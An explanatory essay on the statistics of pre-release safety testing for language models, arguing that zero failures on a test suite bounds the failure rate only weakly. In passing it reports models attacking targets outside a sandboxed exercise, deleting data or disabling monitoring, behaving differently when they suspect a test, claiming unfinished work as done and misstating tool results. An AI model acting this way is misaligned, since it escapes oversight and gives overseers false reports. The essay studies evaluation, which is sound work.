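# Why a perfect pass rate on a pre-release test suite is weak evidence of safety

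## Test suites, failure rates and what counts as evidence

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text and, increasingly, carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Before releasing one, its developer tests it for safety by giving it a prepared set of inputs and counting the responses that break the developer's rules. Sometimes none do, and the developer reports "0% failures" or "100% passed" in the system card, the safety document published with a new model.

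A perfect pass rate on a pre-release test suite is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The reasons are partly statistical, but also include how developers build the tests and how models behave during testing.

### What a suite contains and who marks it

A test suite is a fixed, finite set of test inputs with a rule for judging each response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a current example. The suite includes conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, which OpenAI chose because its existing models were not yet handling them well. Separate tests cover users under 18, requests that combine text with images, jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of its refusals) and prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. Another group of tests checks whether the model respects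 limits on its own work. In one set, each test begins just after a second model has blocked a command as unsafe, and the model under test fails if it retries something similar or looks for a way around the block.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a set of harmful requests that spans 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic pairs these with a matching set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would pass the harmful set. For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user.

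A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether each response is a failure. An ordinary program can check whether the model obtained a secret file. Most questions need judgement, and developers often give the job to a language model with written instructions. The judgement can be close. In one of Anthropic's tests on illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but explained in some detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and it counted many responses of this kind as failures even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have produced a higher pass rate for the same model.

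A perfect pass rate means that one grader judged no test a failure when one version of a model ran through one list of inputs under one set of settings. Different settings can change the result. On Anthropic's harmless requests, where a failure is an unnecessary refusal, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of the time when testers used the API without a system prompt. The same model refused 0.34% of the time in the claude.ai consumer product, where Anthropic adds a system prompt.

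### Three claims that people rest on a pass

The most modest claim a perfect pass rate can support is that known faults have not returned. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from autumn 2026, when SecureBio, an outside group, tested the model for biological risks. With its separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which sent back an updated variant that refused every one. This perfect pass is good evidence because the testers already had the requests that exposed a particular weakness, and those requests no longer worked. Software engineers call this regression testing, and OpenAI routinely does it with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. The tests don't need to resemble ordinary use.

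A more ambitious claim is that the model's failure rate is below some figure. The failure rate is the probability that one use of the model in deployment produces a failure. It is defined only for a particular mix of uses, including how much of the traffic is homework, how much is code, and how many users are in distress or trying to make the model fail. Engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in real use its operational profile. If the profile changes, the failure rate can change even when the model stays the same.

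Suites made of hard cases do not sample that profile, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard cases do not represent average traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues come much closer in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and use a grader to count the failures. From that count they can estimate a failure rate in roughly the ordinary sense.

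Most readers of a system card want to know whether the model is safe. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the company's most aligned so far, meaning the one that best does what people intend. As part of its evidence, the page cites a test in which a model faces a very hard or impossible hacking exercise and could cheat by attacking a system outside it. The previous model went outside the exercise in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%.

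The system card is more cautious about the same test. The test used only two planted services and unusually difficult problems, and OpenAI warns that a zero result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. Other results in the card support this warning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions left open whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), compared with zero in OpenAI's test of roughly the same behavior. With a more explicit prohibition, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the setting was a simulation, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced its behavior.

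### How much a pass should move anyone

An assessor's prior is what they believed about the model's failure rate before seeing the test results. For a simple calculation, it can be reduced to the probability that the model is safe, where "safe" means a failure rate below the level the assessor has decided to tolerate. The remaining question is how far a perfect pass should shift that probability.

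The standard answer is the likelihood ratio, the chance of a perfect pass if the model is safe divided by the chance of one if it is unsafe:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for updating a belief on evidence, takes a simple form when one works in odds. The odds of safety are the probability that the model is safe divided by the probability that it is not, so that 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 90% to odds of 9. Then

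$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times LR$$

In words, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the assessor exactly where they started.

Suppose that safe models pass a certain suite 98% of the time and unsafe ones pass it 80% of the time (these numbers are invented). A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. This changes an assessor's estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 55%, from 90% to 92%, or from 10% to 12%.

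The ratio is low because unsafe models pass 80% of the time. Raising the pass rate of safe models from 98% to 100% would only bring it to 1.25. If unsafe models passed 5% of the time instead, the ratio would be nearly 20, and the assessor who started at 50% would end up at 95%. A perfect pass doesn't show which of these suites produced it. To find out, somebody has to run the suite on models they already know to be flawed.

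Suppose the model fails the invented suite. Safe models fail it 2% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, a ratio of one to ten, so an assessor who thought the model was 50% likely to be safe should now put that at about 9%. Failing this suite is therefore strong evidence that a model is unsafe, while passing it is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Dijkstra's remark, and where it goes too far

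Programmers have said since the end of the 1960s that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The slogan comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests therefore covers a negligible fraction of the possibilities and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

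Taken literally, this claim is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out a small exception, which is that a function with only a few possible inputs can be tested on all of them. A different exception matters for language models, and it depends on the standard Dijkstra set. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he insists that a programmer has done a decent job only when the program is flawless, and that working properly most of the time does not count. By that standard he was right to call random sampling "hopelessly inadequate", because one wrong product among 2^54 makes the multiplier incorrect, and sampling will almost certainly miss it.

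A claim about a failure rate is weaker than a claim of correctness, and random sampling can support it. If the tests are drawn at random from the operational profile and all of them pass, the result puts an upper bound on the failure rate. That bound depends on the number of tests, not on the share of all possible inputs they cover. Opinion polls work for the same reason, since a thousand randomly chosen voters give about as precise an estimate for a large country as for a small one. Dijkstra's point that tests cover only a "negligible fraction" of inputs is therefore a sound objection to a claim of correctness, but not to a claim about a failure rate.

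The part of his worry that still holds is about scale. At NATO's software engineering conference in 1969, where Dijkstra repeated the remark, someone asked how often obscure errors turn up in practice. Peter Lucas, who had just described a compiler bug that random tests would not easily have found, replied that nobody knows. Another participant, Reynolds, added that such bugs become more likely to appear as time passes and more people use the program. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) makes the same point about language models. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Even if the tests match real use perfectly, a rare failure has far more chances to occur in deployment.

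### A thousand clean tests and ten million conversations

For example, a developer runs 1,000 prompts through a model, once each, and the grader finds no failures. The developer then releases the model, and people hold 10 million conversations with it every day.

Be generous and assume that the prompts are a random draw from those future conversations and that the grader never errs. A model that fails in 1 conversation out of 100 would get through 1,000 tests cleanly with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The clean result has more or less ruled that model out, which is worth knowing. A model that fails in 1 conversation out of 10,000 would get through about 90% of the time, and once released it would produce 1,000 failures a day. Compare it with a model that fails once in 10 million conversations, or about once a day. That one passes practically always, so the likelihood ratio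 between the two is about 1.1. The suite can barely tell one failure a day from a thousand. (For 1,000 clean tests, the conventional ceiling comes out at about 0.3%.)

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 of the responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or disabling monitoring. If OpenAI had run only a random 1,000 of those tasks, it would have had a slightly better than even chance of seeing no serious flags.

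All of this arithmetic leans on the generous assumptions. When one of them breaks, unsafe models usually find it easier to pass, and the likelihood ratio sinks towards 1. To get from a perfect pass to a low failure rate, one needs the following:

1. The tests represent real use. They are a random draw from the operational profile, or else somebody knows how they differ from it and can correct for the difference.
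2. There are enough runs, which means repeats as well as prompts. Jones and colleagues found that a prompt which draws a refusal most of the time can still, on some tries, draw useful instructions for something dangerous.
3. The grader sees the failure when it happens. Williams and colleagues validated their graders and still caution that they may be imperfect.
4. Nobody has fitted the model to the suite. If developers adjust a model until it passes these particular prompts, the pass mostly shows that the adjusting worked. OpenAI wrote its test with the blocked commands only after Astra had finished training, which closes the most direct route.
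5. The model behaves the same way under test as it does in use. Models sometimes work out that they are in an evaluation, and may then act differently.

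## What zero failures in a random sample of tests can show

Suppose again that the developer's 1,000 prompts are drawn at random from real use and that the grader never errs. Suppose also that no test influences another. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets much the same conditions for software of any kind. It requires that testers detect every failure and that future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Few real test suites come close to meeting these conditions. The ideal case is still useful because it sets an upper limit on what a clean result could show by itself, and one short formula gives that limit.

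### The 95% upper bound and the rule of three

Let p be the model's failure rate. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a great surprise. By convention, statisticians rule out every failure rate at which the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is the value of p that solves

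$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound, and it has a simple approximation. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is simple enough to work out mentally while reading a system card.

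For 1,000 clean tests, the exact formula gives a bound of 0.299% and the shortcut gives 0.3%. In small samples, the shortcut slightly overstates the bound. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that a check of an AI evaluation procedure found no false alarms in 20 components. The exact bound for that result is 13.9%, and the shortcut gives 15%. The paper presents the result as the 13.9% bound and warns against reading it as proof that the evaluator has no false positives.

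That warning comes from medicine, where small trials often end without a bad reaction. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

After 1,000 tests with no failures, a failure rate of 0.3% is still possible. In the running example, with 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 30,000 failures a day. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

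| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure to get the bound down to one in a million, and 30 million, which is three full days of the model's traffic, to get it down to one failure a day.

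The bound also applies only to the overall failure rate across all conversations. If 1% of conversations come from people in distress, only about ten of the 1,000 prompts do. Ten passes don't rule out a failure rate as high as 26% among those people.

The mathematics doesn't require a 95% confidence level. At 99%, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, and Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate both levels but endorse neither as a general standard. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the standard from how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that the assessor initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, a run of tests without failures must then shift the odds toward "safe" by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means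 a failure rate of 0.1% and "safe" means half that, this takes about 9,200 tests. If both rates are a tenth as high, it takes about 92,000.

Kaur also calculates what a perfect score on each of eight widely used safety suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items, could show if the prompts were independent random draws. Passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, would put an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass them all 59% of the time. Passing all 2,100 items of the largest suite would lower the bound to 0.14%.

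Kaur rejects the claim that such benchmarks are worthless. Seven of the eight suites are big enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. A clean run of 520 tests raises the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by a likelihood ratio of about 14, but it raises the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a ratio of only 1.3. A clean run is therefore good evidence against failure rates that are high compared with 1/n, where n is the number of tests, but it is nearly useless for distinguishing between low rates.

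Calculating an upper bound on the failure rate requires knowing n, the number of tests. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests. A 0% reported without n could come from 50 prompts or 50,000, and the bounds for those two cases differ by a factor of about 1,000.

### The bound is not an estimate

The tests rule out failure rates above 0.3%, but they don't show where below that the true rate lies. The developer's model may fail in 1 conversation out of 4,000 or in none at all, and the 1,000 tests would probably give the same result either way.

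The "95%" describes the method. An assessor who always calculates bounds this way, whatever the number of failures, will set the bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. The figure does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound calculated from a particular sample.

A failure rate is hard to estimate directly from zero failures. Dividing failures by tests gives 0/1,000, or exactly zero, which nobody should believe. Williams and colleagues needed usable numbers for categories with no failures, so they added half a failure to each count and one to the number of tests. This standard correction would turn 0 in 1,000 into 0.05%. Another standard correction, which adds one failure and two tests, would give 0.1%. In the running example, that is the difference between 5,000 and 10,000 failures a day, and it comes entirely from the choice of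 correction.

OpenAI's own figures show that a test score can stay at zero while the real failure rate rises. Four successive models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) all scored 0.0% unsafe on its set of hard prompts about extremism. For the same models in real use, Williams and colleagues measured extremist content at 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses. The real rate rose about eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The test prompts were not a random sample, but a random sample of the same size wouldn't have helped much. Even at GPT-5.4's rate, 1,000 random responses would have contained no extremist content about 95% of the time.

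A perfect score can also be weaker evidence than an imperfect one. Two failures in 10,000 random tests give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.06%, while no failures in 1,000 tests give a bound of about 0.3%. A reader who sees only the pass rates, 99.98% and 100%, will rank the model with the weaker guarantee higher.

### How long the good luck should last

Most people who read a pass rate want to know how likely it is that things will go well from here. The 95% bound does not answer that. An answer needs a prior, and the simplest is the uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the tests. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule turns this flat distribution into one with density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which is heaped up near zero. The chance that the next m uses are all clean is the average of (1 − p)^m over that distribution:

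$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

With m = 1 this is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century and applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After the developer's 1,000 clean tests, it gives a probability of 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%, that the next conversation will be free of failures. For a whole day of conversations (m = 10 million), the chance of no failures is about 1 in 10,000. The chance falls to one half after roughly 1,000 conversations, which the released model handles in about nine seconds.

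Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same kind of result for software that runs continuously, where one counts hours instead of uses. They assumed that failures arrive at some constant but unknown rate. To represent ignorance of that rate they first considered a common choice of prior, but it breaks down when the data contain no failures, because the resulting probabilities have no finite total. So they treated all rates as equally likely. After a failure-free time t₀, the chance of surviving a further time t is then

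$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t+t_0}$$

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of running for another 99,000. To be 95% sure that a program will run for a given period without failing, a tester must first see it run without failing for 19 times as long. For the model with 10 million conversations a day, being 95% sure of one day without a failure would take about 190 million tests without a failure.

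A developer could fairly object that a uniform prior puts 99% of its weight on failure rates above 1 in 100, which nobody who has used a current model for a week believes. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own prior is also rather unrealistic, but argue that no change in how ignorance is represented would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An assessor with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate may well be confident after 1,000 clean tests, but nearly all of that confidence will have come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini add that, without a very strong prior, Bayesian and classical calculations generally agree to within a factor of ten. With the uniform prior they agree much more closely, since the Bayesian calculation also gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests.

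### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. An often-quoted figure for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By their formula, it would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 100,000 years, to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure.

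In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the case in more detail in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a 10-hour mission, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it fails would take an average of 1,141,550 years. Testing ten copies at once would reduce this to 114,155 years, a hundred to 11,415, and ten thousand to 114. These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

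Even those figures understate the time needed, because a single failure is weak evidence of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli require three failures to distinguish the system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. With 10,000 copies, that takes 342 years. By the rule of three, a failure-free run would have to last just as long to give a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁹ on the probability of failure per mission.

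Programmers fix bugs as they appear, so a program's record of improvement may itself be evidence of how reliable it has become. Statisticians use reliability growth models to fit a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and extend it. Butler and Finelli tried one of these models on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. For one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth.

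A controller that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a 10-hour mission, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per mission means about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to find and remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. The 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

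The calculation extrapolates a line through six points across many orders of magnitude, so 23 bugs is at best a rough estimate. But the extrapolation favours the method, because it assumes that improvement continues at the same pace and that every fix works. The method is limited because rarer faults take longer to appear, however good the programmers are.

Fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and the record from before the fix contains no information about the new fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore recommends the conservative rule of treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last fix. The rule suits a language model at least as well, because another round of training can change its behaviour on any input. A developer who gets 1,000 clean results, retrains the model and gets another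 1,000 has only 1,000 clean tests of the model it will release.

### Systems that engineers can test faster than they run

Butler and Finelli's own paper contains the best reply to its title. Their long waits assume that testing an input takes about as long as handling it in service. If R is the time it takes to test one input, K the number of inputs per unit of time in service, t the length of a mission and P the tolerated probability of failure per mission, the expected time to the first failure on test is

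$$D = \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

A system that receives few inputs in service has few chances to fail there. If testers can nevertheless feed it inputs at full speed, the centuries melt away. With a tenth of a second per test, and again a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in 10 hours, Butler and Finelli give these times for a single copy:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
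| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They gave this little emphasis. A flight controller's designer can't limit it to one input a month. Slow systems are usually slow because each input takes a lot of work, so R tends to grow as K shrinks. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

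But some important systems do fit the lower rows of the table. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor acts only when something else goes wrong, and engineers can test it repeatedly with simulated emergencies. Littlewood calculates that about 46,000 demands without a failure would give 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 10,000. Engineers ran a test on that scale for the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

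So the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper showed how much failure-free operation each claim requires and left readers to judge whether they could achieve it. Readers often took the paper to set a fixed limit of around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, which Littlewood and Strigini denied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

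A chat model with 10 million conversations a day handles more than 100 a second, so it gets requests more often than the flight controller does. But running another copy of the model takes only computing time. A company that can serve 10 million conversations a day can run 3 million test conversations on the same machines in about seven hours. In three days it could run 30 million, enough to lower the bound to one failure a day, so generating enough responses is no longer the obstacle to testing for failures at these rates.

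Judging the outputs is harder, as Butler and Finelli warned. Williams and colleagues had a reasoning model grade responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so grading also takes a lot of computation. In practice, samples have been smaller than the hardware would allow. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur at least 50 times a day in a model that has 10 million conversations a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

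The threshold was higher still for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real responses for new kinds and found none. The rule of three would put the bound at about 1 in 230,000. They claimed only 1 in 35,000, because they assumed it would take ten examples to detect a new kind and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same shift in conventional software. Cheap computers made enormous simulated tests feasible, and doubts about the test equipment and whatever judged the answers then limited confidence.

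Running copies in parallel is also not enough when the tolerated failure rate is very low. If a failure is so serious that the developer wants to show it happens at most once every ten years across the whole deployment, the test needs thirty years' worth of deployment traffic without a failure. A test fleet as large as the deployment would take thirty years to produce that much traffic.

Models that carry out long tasks as agents, using software tools, lose much of the advantage that chat models have. Each task gives the model many chances to fail. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a task and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, about 1 task in 5,000 goes wrong. Tests are also slow, because the agent waits for programs to run and websites to respond. If a task takes five hours, 3 million clean tests take 15 million hours, which is about 1,700 years for one copy of the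 model or two months for 10,000 copies running at once.

Agents are harder to test this way because their tasks depend on the systems around them. A tester can replay a customer's question any number of times, but a single agent run can depend, according to OpenAI, on hundreds of tool calls, the state of a code repository, responses from other computers and intermittent faults. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools, and tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. At first, a third model that compared simulated runs with real ones picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time,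 a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Even if the simulation had been perfect and all 120,000 runs had been free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1 in 40,000 tasks.

Companies that deploy agents work with far smaller numbers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer service agents in simulation, in batches of 100 runs that finish in under ten minutes. At ten minutes a batch, 3 million runs would take about seven months if the batches ran one after another. In the simulation, any tool that would read or change a customer's records returns an invented reply in the right format. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they affected any customers. But the simulation deliberately stops short of the bank's real systems, so no number of clean batches can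 put a bound on the failures that start there.

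## Tests that are not a random sample of real use

The rule of three applies when test prompts are a random sample of real use. For most safety suites, policy experts write prompts by hand, engineers collect conversations in which an earlier model went wrong, or programs fill in templates. If a model passes all 1,000 prompts in such a suite, a developer can still divide 3 by 1,000, but the resulting 0.3% is at best a bound on the failure rate for similar prompts, and it may not hold for the conversations people will have with the model.

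### Shares of use and shares of the suite

Suppose someone sorts all conversations into types, with each conversation in exactly one type. Let wᵢ be type i's share of real use and fᵢ the model's failure rate within that type. The failure rate in deployment is then

$$p = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

The suite has its own mix of types. If vᵢ is type i's share of the tests, a random test from the suite fails with probability

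$$q = \sum_i v_i f_i$$

A perfect pass puts a bound on q. The same bound holds for p if the suite's shares match the shares in use. Otherwise the assessor needs to know something more about the separate failure rates. Here is an invented example:

| Type of conversation | Share of use | Share of suite | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 1% | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Other requests | 94% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
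| Anything in a language outside the suite | 5% | 0% | 1 in 10 |

This model would pass every prompt in a suite of 1,000 such prompts 98.6% of the time. In deployment it would fail in 0.51% of conversations, or about 51,000 times a day in the running example. After a perfect result, an assessor using the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3%. The method would therefore be wrong 98.6% of the time for this model, although it is meant to be wrong at most 5% of the time.

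An assessor who knows the shares of use can partly correct for the mismatch, provided that the tests within each type are a fair sample of that type. With nᵢ tests of type i, the chance of a clean run is about e raised to the power −Σnᵢfᵢ, which stays above 5% as long as Σnᵢfᵢ is below 3. The worst model that meets this condition has all its failures in the type with the most use per test, so the bound is

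$$p \lesssim 3 \times \max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

If the suite mirrors real use, this bound reduces to 3/n. In the example, 50 tests cover 94% of use, which gives a bound of about 5.6%. The model could fail in every conversation in the untested languages, which raises the bound by another five percentage points. Adding 10,000 more harmful requests to the suite would not change either figure.

The software engineer John Musa and two colleagues introduced the operational profile in a 1987 book. A profile is a complete list of what a system does, with a probability for each item, and testers draw test cases in those proportions. In an example from Musa (1999), 18% of a telephone system's operations are one kind of answered voice call, 17% are the same kind of call when nobody answers, 15% are faxes, and other operations make up the rest. Musa (1996) writes in *The Operational Profile* that the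 profile's original purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that measurements of reliability would reflect real use. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) adds that a profile must include infrequent and exceptional uses as well as typical ones.

A telephone system has few enough operations to list, but people can type anything into a chat model, so no list of input types will be both short and complete. A developer's closest substitute for an operational profile is a record of what people typed into the previous model.

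### Whether hard tests overstate the risk

Developers can reasonably reply that they choose difficult prompts on purpose, and that ordinary conversations should be easier for a model that handles those. In the notation above, they expect q to be larger than p, so any upper bound on q is also an upper bound on p.

Williams and colleagues found that hard test prompts overstated how often some kinds of failure occur in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of OpenAI's hard prompts about harassment, about 330 times the rate in real use, where harassment turned up in 63 of every 100,000 replies. For sexual content, the factor was about 60.

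The argument that passing hard tests shows a model is safe in ordinary use works best when each hard test is an ordinary request with something added. If a model refuses to help with a poison even when the user tries an elaborate jailbreak, it will very probably refuse the plain request too. The suite must also test for the failures that matter in use and include every type of conversation in which they are more common.

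How difficult a test is also depends on the model. OpenAI's hard prompts are ones on which earlier models misbehaved, and the next model may have trouble with different ones. Salako and Zhao (2022) note in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that when software passes every test its testers expected to be difficult, the tests may not have been difficult for that software.

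GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% unsafe on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing (illegal acts that involve no direct violence). In real use, it helped with such acts in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies. The two figures are compatible, because under the rule of three it would take more than 26,000 prompts without an unsafe reply to rule out a rate that low. But a reader could easily have mistaken the zero for an estimate of the real rate. Williams and colleagues tried to convert scores on hard prompts into real rates by fitting a line through the results of three earlier models. For this category, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the actual rate.

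Hard prompts also test only the failures that somebody has chosen to write them for. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the four most common in GPT-5.4's real use were presenting information as true when its own reasoning indicated otherwise (322 per 100,000 replies), claiming to have finished work that it had not (259), hiding uncertainty (247) and misstating or inventing the results of tools (207). OpenAI's hard prompts covered none of these, so passing every one of them would have been no evidence about any of the four.

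### A thousand prompts from fifty templates

Even a suite with the right mix of prompt types can provide less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose the developer wrote 50 templates, such as a role-play that ends in a request for a dangerous recipe, and filled in each one 20 times with different details to make 1,000 prompts. If the model refuses one version of the role-play, it will probably refuse the other 19, so those refusals add little evidence.

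Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two prompts from the same template are no more alike in their results than two prompts from different templates, and 1 if all prompts from a template always give the same result. With m prompts per template, the variance of the overall score is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

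The effective number of tests is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 prompts then count as about 95 independent prompts, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

| Correlation within templates | Effective tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
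| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. If the developer filled in each template 200 times instead of 20, the suite would grow to 10,000 prompts, but the effective number of tests would rise only from 95 to 99.5. At the same correlation, a suite of 1,000 prompts from 500 templates is equivalent to 667 independent tests and gives a bound of 0.45%.

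These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average score, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all. In the example, if about 1 template in 17 fails roughly half the time and the others never fail, the exact bound is 3.0%, close to the approximation. If instead nearly every template fails very occasionally and a rare one always fails, the correlation can still be 0.5, but the exact bound falls to about 0.6%. The 3% figure is therefore at the cautious end of the range.

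Measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 within templates on a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates, this rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within repositories was about 0.04. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark that generates about 45 questions from each rule, has a correlation close to 0.9, so its roughly 5,000 questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones. All three benchmarks measure skill, so the correlation among jailbreaks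 from one template could be higher or lower.

When every prompt passes, the results don't vary, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation between results from the same template. Evaluators can still assume the worst case, which is perfect correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that each cluster then counts as a single observation, which here would leave 50 tests.

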